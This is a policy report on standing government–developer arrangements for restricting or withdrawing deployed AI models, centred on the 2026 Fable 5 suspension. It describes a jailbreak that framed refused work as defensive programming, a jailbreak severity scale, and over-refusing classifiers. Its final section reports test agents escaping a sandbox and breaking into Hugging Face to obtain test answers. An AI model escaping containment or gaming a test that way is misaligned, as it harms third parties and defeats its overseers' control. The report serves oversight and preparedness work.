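# Standing arrangements between governments and frontier AI developers for restricting or withdrawing a deployed model

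## What has to be settled before an emergency

A standing arrangement between a government and an AI developer is a set of contacts, terms and procedures that the two agree on before an emergency, so that the government can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw a model that people outside the company already use. It concerns frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that train and offer models at or near the most capable level. Officials might want such a model offline because criminals are using it to break into computer systems, or because someone has found a jailbreak, a technique that gets past the model's safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that keep people from using it for harm). In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time,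 so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Developers and government institutes test these models before release, but some dangers show up only afterwards. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons. A general-purpose model has far more uses than testers can try, so they miss some dangers. A model can also become more capable after release, when users connect it to new tools or find better ways of prompting it, or when the developer ships a series of small updates without repeating the full tests.

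### How a model reaches its users

Whether anyone can still restrict or withdraw a model in an emergency depends on who holds its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a business partner controls. Users send in text or files and get answers back, but never hold a copy of the weights.

People reach the model by three main routes. Ordinary users open the developer's app or website. Programmers connect their software to the developer's programming interface (API), so a bank's help desk may run on the model without customers knowing. On these two routes, the developer operates the service and can change a filter, block an account or switch the model off.

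The third route is through cloud companies, which resell access to their own customers. Either the developer or the cloud company may operate the models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the models behind that product, while Amazon Web Services (AWS) handles login and billing. On Amazon Bedrock, another AWS service with many of the same models, AWS runs them itself. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, model providers cannot enter the accounts where their models run on Bedrock, so Anthropic has to ask AWS to cut off access there. During the June suspension, AWS posted a status notice, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. A government that can contact only the developer therefore still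 depends on the cloud company's staff to carry out part of the withdrawal.

Developers who publish a model's weights for download give up nearly all of their power to restrict or withdraw it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do (monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, discontinue the model) and says developers lose each of these options for every downloaded copy. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still take the files down. That stops many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but a determined user can find a copy elsewhere. Developers can also embed watermarks or fingerprints that help trace modified copies to their source. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these as a partial aid to monitoring that is harder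 to sustain once the weights are released, and says a downloaded model cannot be retracted. If thieves copied a hosted model's weights, its developer would be in much the same position, though no public case had been confirmed as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

An emergency arrangement of this kind can therefore cover hosted models and not much else, and even there the benefit may not last. The same report put the best hosted models less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones, so withdrawing a model because of a dangerous ability may only prevent access to that ability until a downloadable model has it too.

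### What a government can ask for, and how firmly

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the developer's options into limits on who can use the model, how often, with which features, and for what purposes, plus shutdown. Three terms are enough for most of what a government and a company need to discuss.

Restricting a model means limiting some uses or users while the rest continue. A developer might block certain accounts, filter out answers that look like malware, or stop the model from browsing the web. It can also cut off everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services.

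A rollback returns users to an earlier version of a model. OpenAI did this on its own initiative in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a quick partial fix late on a Sunday night, made by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and then a full rollback that began on Monday and took around 24 hours. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and engineers may not know this in the first hours.

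Withdrawing a model means ending all outside access to it. The developer keeps the weights and can bring the model back, so withdrawal is less final than deletion.

A government can request any of these, secure the developer's agreement to it by contract, or order it. The developer may lawfully refuse a request. If it breaks a contractual promise to act under stated conditions, the government has whatever remedy the contract and the courts provide, which may be no more than ending the agreement. Refusing an order carries a legal penalty. In the June case, the government moved from a request to an order within a day. Officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and the order followed that afternoon.

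O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a developer's terms of use allow it to restrict or end service in an emergency. Without such a clause, a developer that agrees to a government's request to restrict or withdraw a model may breach its contracts with customers.

### The public bodies involved

In the United States, the developers' usual government counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MeriTalk, a trade news site, reported that CAISI has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government evaluators examine models before release and keep testing them after deployment. ExecutiveGov reported more than 40 completed evaluations as of spring 2026. The agreements are voluntary and the evaluations are unclassified, according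 to NIST's page, which now calls the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Two other US agencies have a role when the danger is a cyberattack or the evidence is secret. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, works with private companies responding to attacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

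Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Before the June suspension, it had helped test the safeguards of one of the two models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the most general AI models under the EU's AI Act. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have committed to reporting serious incidents to the AI Office.

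### Seven steps and two tests

From the first sign of trouble to the model's return, the task runs through seven steps.

1. Warning. A user, a security researcher, another company, an agency or the developer's own monitoring reports something dangerous.
2. Verification. People with the right skills reproduce the finding and check whether the model adds anything to what other available tools can do.
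3. Decision. An official with the authority to do so concludes that the danger justifies action, and picks a measure.
4. Contact. The official reaches somebody at the developer who can act, and that person makes sure the caller is genuine.
5. Action. Engineers change the filters, switch versions or end access, and the resellers do the same on their own systems.
6. Confirmation. Someone checks that the measure has taken hold on every route and reports back.
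7. Restoration. The two sides settle what counts as a sufficient fix, test it and bring the model back. This too can happen route by route: in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave a date for its own app and programming interface and promised the cloud services only "as quickly as possible".

Other schemes divide the work into fewer stages. O'Brien and colleagues adapted a NIST guide to computer security incidents into a plan for companies with four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes four stages in China's Emergency Response Law, which is a plan for a state: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. With a hosted model, one organisation may make the decision while another, possibly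 in a different country, is the one able to carry it out, so contact and confirmation need their own steps.

Two tests apply at every step. The first is how binding the arrangement is, which depends on who must do what, what the penalty is for not doing it, and who can review the decision afterwards. The test includes review because the government can have duties too, such as showing its evidence or lifting a measure once the developer has fixed the fault.

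The second test is how fast the arrangement works, meaning how long each step takes and who can be reached at night. Most steps have to wait for the one before, so their times add up. An official who gets an answer in ten minutes may still wait a day for the result if the measure is a rollback like OpenAI's. Orders can also come outside office hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the June order reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Washington time. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers build on the security operations centres that many large companies staff around the clock, and set a chain of command for when the top decision-makers are unavailable.

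An arrangement can provide speed or accountability without the other. A statute with heavy fines is of little use in an overnight emergency if nobody at the agency knows whom to call. Two officials who trust each other may get a model restricted within an hour, but leave its users with no record of the reason and nobody to appeal to.

### Why arrange it in advance, and what could go wrong

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that states need to know who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before a model crosses a danger threshold. They drew up four kinds of crisis scenario (loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats that AI makes worse) and listed 65 capabilities a government might need. For 13 of these, they judged whether a government could act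 in time in each scenario. In the vast majority of cases, they thought it could not without specific preparation. The shortfall tended to be worse where the government would have to act on private AI infrastructure.

The researchers found that few scenarios called for containing a deployed model. But when they counted only measures that could break the chain of events without serious harm to others, containment ranked first among the measures they had rated, at 32 percent of scenarios. The numbers are small and come from a pilot in which the team did the rating itself, at most twice for each capability, and the researchers describe the ranking as tentative.

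Officials who have to find out during an emergency whom to call, what the company can do and which law applies will spend the first hours on that. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown can also break products built on a model, and that in some industries people could die as a result. They want developers and customers to agree beforehand on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also expect companies to grow more reluctant to pull a model as more customers depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. The two models in the June case had also been out for only three days, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) still found frustration across the cybersecurity and technology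 sectors.

The main worry about an easy channel is misuse. If officials can get a model withdrawn from millions of people with a phone call, they may do so on weak evidence or for reasons that have little to do with safety. A company that wants the government's contracts and goodwill may find even a polite request hard to refuse. Other businesses can also apply pressure. Axios reported that Amazon and at least five other companies had called senior officials before the June order. Amazon's researchers did have a finding to report, and the calls don't prove bad faith. But companies sometimes gain from a competitor's trouble, so the verification step has to work no matter who brings the warning.

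The lack of a standing channel gives developers little protection against abrupt or poorly explained orders. After the June suspension, Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The US government had acted anyway, with an order that took effect immediately and, by the company's account, gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Even a voluntary agreement could provide some of this if it required the government to put its evidence in writing and set a date on which the restriction lapses unless an official renews it.

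## A worked case: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that before June 2026, the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The case is unusually well documented, often to the hour, because both sides talked to reporters as it unfolded. Many sources spoke anonymously and had an interest in how the story was told, so their accounts conflict in places. All times here are Washington time.

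### Release, with the government informed

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting trusted organisations find and repair flaws in their software before attackers find them. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, another person close to Anthropic said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

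Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models, including in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second quarrel, drawing on the Washington Post. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, and therefore before Amazon reported any jailbreak.

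Some weeks before the June order, as part of the same dispute, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a single customer, a global telecommunications company, from Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly.

### From Amazon's report to the Commerce letter

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. In the days after the release, its researchers tested Fable 5 and got past some of its safeguards by presenting work the model would otherwise refuse as ordinary defensive programming. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan.

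Their sources on Amazon's side say the White House learned of the finding almost by accident. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. Nolan cites a different version from Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reports that Amazon's call took place on Thursday night and that calls from the other companies continued into Friday morning.

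When a House committee asked about Jassy's part in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, would neither confirm nor deny it. He testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

On Friday, June 12, after the hours of talks that officials described to Axios, the government called Anthropic at 1 pm. According to an Anthropic source, the caller gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. Over the weekend, David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he had refused. The two accounts differ on whether the government ever gave Anthropic the option of a fix, and 90 minutes would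 have been very little time to make one. Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow. Politico, cited by Nolan, reported that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

The deadline passed at 2:30 pm, and at 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, by which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The exports in this case included any access by a foreign national, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Kessler told the committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the rules for such letters did not require one.

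Read literally, the letter only restricted access and let Americans keep using both models, but Anthropic could not tell which users were American. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official's account that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### How access ended

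Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, gives the most exact record of the cut-off. Willison, a programmer, could still use Fable 5 through Anthropic's app at 9:01 pm, and ran a script that sent the model a greeting through the programming interface about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 pm, but at 9:59 pm the script got an error message with advice to use an older model, Opus 4.8, and a link to Anthropic's statement. This is one user's log, so others may have lost access at different times, but it fits Axios' report that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

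Willison was quoting the statement by 9:01 pm, so Anthropic had published it by then. Customers who saw it had about an hour to switch models, and others found out from the error. Among resellers, GitHub (2026) had offered Fable 5 in its Copilot programming assistant since the day of release. It added a note to its launch announcement saying that it had followed Anthropic's announcement by suspending access the same day. The copy of AWS's status notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) lists the withdrawal as a "minor" outage.

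Customers abroad were in the same position. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before the suspension. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to infrastructure that someone else can unplug.

### The dispute over the evidence

The government's stated fear went beyond Amazon's report. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through diversion. Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan noted that Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Officials also objected to Anthropic's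 attitude. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's reaction to the warning, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the affair.

Anthropic held that the report showed very little. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. It then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

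Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The company says it deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, so that a jailbreak has to get through a wide margin before it reaches anything dangerous. By this account, Amazon's technique got into that margin but did not reach anything dangerous. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

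Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the model's answers into working test scripts took several manual steps. She thought the behaviour was what defenders need from a model, and that no developer could remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. By Moussouris's account, her fellow signatories had not yet read the report, so the letter is better evidence of how the profession saw the order than of what the report showed.

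Anthropic itself, however, had judged a model with these abilities too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reasonably argues that if people can easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose a risk large enough that governments would step in if another technology posed it.

Anthropic's comparison answers this only in part. If a small, older model can write the same code, Fable 5 added little in the cases that Amazon reported. The comparison is weaker evidence about what else a more patient user might have got from Fable 5 with the same technique, which is presumably what an intelligence agency would worry about. But none of the officials quoted in the press gave an example of the technique producing anything worse. An administration official's reason for treating Fable 5 differently from its competitors was the general ability of Mythos, which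 the government had known about since April.

It is also unclear how much the government had checked before it acted. Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention, but Axios gives no date for them. If Amazon's warning came on Thursday night, the government had less than a day to run them before the letter.

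Two public accounts of CAISI's judgement appear to conflict. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first round of changes not good enough. Both could be true, since safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still fail to stop one technique. A published evaluation would settle the question, but the Center for AI Safety cites reports that officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

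### Getting the models back

Talks began at once. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown spoke several times over the weekend with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and by Sunday, June 14, senior technical staff from the company were in Washington. By Tuesday the talks had ended without a result. Herrera and Nolan reported that, according to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, while many security specialists say all current models are open to some kind of jailbreak. On Thursday, June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a common way of judging future jailbreaks. The same day, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about what the action meant for other AI companies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

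Much of the work after that was technical. Brown and government specialists went line by line through how the models behave under stress, a source told Axios. CAISI, the NSA, the White House science office, the cyber director and the Treasury's chief information officer all took part. Another source said the government had held scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue. The agency heads gave their approval one by one.

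Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter of June 26, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed barred even though it had the stronger safeguards, probably because the government could check the users of Mythos 5 by name but could not check the general public that way.

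The controls on both models ended on Tuesday, June 30. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, and GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot that evening.

### A stricter filter and a conditional letter

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When a request is blocked, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

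Anthropic said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. The rate of false alarms was already high. AWS tells Bedrock customers in *Claude Fable 5* that refusals are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and that their software should treat a refusal as a normal response. If a classifier stops an answer halfway, the customer still pays for the first half. After the models returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders and waste computing power. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, the classifier added very little safety in return for these false alarms.

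Lutnick's letter of June 30, addressed to Brown, withdrew the controls based on three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for security risks and deal with them on its own initiative, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the same three conditions, from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic does not keep its commitments.

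According to the law firm commentary in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are secret, and customers got no right to a warning next time. The arrangement therefore binds only Anthropic, which risks losing its foreign users again if Lutnick's department decides it has fallen short. In September, Lutnick told an interviewer in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), "They've done what we asked".

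### How long each step took

| Step | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to Amazon's warning | June 9 | June 11 | 2 days |
| Warning to ultimatum | June 11 | June 12, 1:00 pm | about a day or less |
| Ultimatum to written order | June 12, 1:00 pm | June 12, 5:21 pm | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| Written order to cut-off | June 12, 5:21 pm | June 12, 9:59 pm | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| Cut-off to approval of Mythos 5 for listed users | June 12 | June 26 | 14 days |
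| Partial approval to end of controls | June 26 | June 30 | 4 days |
| End of controls to return of Fable 5 | June 30 | July 1 | 1 day |

Press reports put the suspension at anywhere from two weeks to 20 days. The controls lasted 18 days, and ordinary users were without Fable 5 for 18 to 19 days. Restoring access took nearly a hundred times as long as shutting the model down, counting the shutdown from the letter.

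The 4 hours and 38 minutes are an upper limit on how long the engineering work took, because Amodei and Lutnick were still discussing what the letter meant for part of that evening, and the company also had to write to customers and contact its resellers. A firm decision might have taken effect sooner. But if a hostile group was using the jailbreak, it kept its access for about a day after the White House heard of it, and most of that day was spent deciding and arguing.

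### What agreed terms could have changed

The argument over what the government had found was the easiest part of the dispute to avoid. Amazon had sent Anthropic its report before the White House was involved, but on Friday evening Anthropic could say only that it believed this report was behind the order. If the government had put its evidence in writing, the two sides could have been discussing the same document by Friday morning. There would also be a record of whether officials had asked for a fix or only for a withdrawal. Some evidence may be too secret to put in a letter to a company, but that doesn't apply to a report the company already has.

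Terms could also have covered the choice of measure. If they had listed what Anthropic can do at short notice, Commerce would have known that sorting users by nationality was not an option. Officials could then have asked for the models to be taken offline or, if they would accept less, kept approved organisations connected, since the government had already vetted 111 of them for the earlier Mythos model. Lutnick's answer to Amodei suggests that he would have accepted only withdrawal that night. Even so, an exemption for vetted defenders might have spared some of them two weeks without Mythos 5. An exemption for the developer's own staff seems even more useful, because the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models the company was supposed to be repairing, and they had to wait until June 26 for permission to use Mythos 5.

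A standing arrangement would probably have saved the most time in the restoration. The US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers arrived wanting to show that they had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA disagreed. Nobody had settled beforehand what a sufficient fix would be, which agency would judge it, or how soon that agency had to answer. With one named agency and one agreed test, Anthropic could have known within days how far short its fix fell. The published accounts do not separate the time spent training and testing the classifier from the time spent in meetings, so any estimate of how many of the 18 days this would have saved is a guess. The technical work would have taken some days under any agreement.

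Better procedure would not have resolved every part of the dispute. The NSA reportedly wanted controls before there was a jailbreak to discuss, and Anthropic thought that a narrow jailbreak could never justify a recall. A shared severity scale, which Anthropic and several other companies have started to draft, would let the two sides describe a finding in the same terms, but they could still disagree about how much risk to accept. The mistrust left over from the Pentagon contract and the Glasswing list would also have remained. A contract between Anthropic and the government cannot stop the head of another company from raising a worry with a cabinet secretary, but it could require the secretary's staff to send the matter to CAISI before anyone sets a deadline.

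A voluntary agreement would also have left Commerce's power to issue the letter unchanged. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route for new releases. Agreed terms might have made the order less likely or better targeted, but they could not have ruled it out.

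## Deciding when to act: triggers, evidence and severity

The White House learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak during a scheduled call about something else. A standing arrangement needs a more reliable way to receive warnings. It also needs a trigger, which is the event or evidence that starts the emergency procedure.

Most warnings so far have come from people with no legal duty to give them. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent incidents involving AI agents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies' own announcements and the companies that agents had broken into. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) Because several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, GovAI concludes that those laws have important gaps.

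### Reporting duties and their deadlines

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty for breaches.

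New York's RAISE Act has the same definition of an incident and the same 24-hour rule, but its ordinary deadline is 72 hours. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state opened its portal for developers on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a reporting law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

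In the European Union, the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, sets deadlines in days, counted from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. For disruption of critical infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused it is enough to require a report, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

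| Rule | Event | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
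| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | In use by signatories |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | In use by signatories |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | In use by signatories |

Most of these deadlines are too long for the reports to serve as emergency warnings. In the June case, the government issued a written order about a day after hearing of the jailbreak, so a company that used its full 2, 3, 5 or 15 days would have reported after the decision. Regulators can still learn from such reports and punish a company that hides something. The 24-hour rules come closest to providing an emergency warning, but they apply only when someone's life or health is already in danger, and police who receive a report may not know whom to contact next. California's emergency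 office may pass reports on to the federal government, but the law doesn't require it to do so or set a deadline.

The public can also send reports to the California office. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. That seems backwards, given how much outsiders have found in this field.

AI companies have no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous incidents, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in September in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*,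 the task force then put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing a process. Developers should report incidents immediately, but they also need to know what counts as an incident and whom to notify.

### Grading a jailbreak

When a warning concerns a jailbreak, officials have to judge how bad it is. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, outlined a scale for this on June 30. Anthropic published a fuller version in early July but still called it an early draft. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes.

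- Capability gain is how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Help that speeds up experts scores higher than help that is useful only to novices. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
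- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

The sum of the scores gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

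In a hypothetical minor finding, a student discovers that a model will point out a security flaw in an old web library if she asks it to grade the code as homework. The trick works the first time, and thousands of people have shared it. But free scanning tools have detected the same flaw for years, so the capability gain is 0 and the finding is rated CJS-0, however popular the trick becomes.

In a hypothetical severe case, someone posts a paragraph on a public forum that makes the model drop its refusals across many kinds of attack. Using it, a person who has never tried a jailbreak can get the model to find unknown flaws in banking, hospital and power grid software that no other available model can find, and to write working attacks on the first try. This finding gets the top score on all four axes and is rated CJS-4.

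Suppose instead that a trusted researcher had found the same paragraph and shown it only to the developer. The discoverability score would fall to 0, lowering the total, although one leaked message could raise both again overnight. Officials should therefore ask for the four scores as well as the level. They have time to wait for a fix while a dangerous technique is still secret, but would lose that time if it became public.

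Capability gain also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. Every scanner detects it today, so the same behaviour scores 0. Whoever scores capability gain therefore has to run the same task that week on competing models and ordinary security tools. Anthropic did this with Amazon's finding in June and reported almost no gain.

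The scale cannot serve as a government's trigger yet. It covers only cyberattacks, and no level leads to a call or a request. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. By then, a government would want the model restricted anyway. A standing arrangement could set an earlier trigger, such as a required call to the government within an hour of any provisional CJS-3. The scale also has no category for a model that does damage without an attacker, as happened in July.

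### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. It had switched off the models' usual safeguards to see their full ability, and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Agents escaped through a service that supplied the sandbox with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. According to OpenAI, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and on a stronger research model that it never meant to release. The research model carried out most of the escape and break-in.

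OpenAI had several earlier warnings. By May 26, agents in a training run had used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed forbidden internet access around that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the package service crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed what they had found and told the service's maker the next day. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 9 agents had found another way out.

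The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face noticed first, with the help of its own AI monitoring, and stopped the intrusion. On July 16, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. OpenAI's investigators did not find login details matching those stolen from Hugging Face until July 20, after a separate alert the day before. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21.

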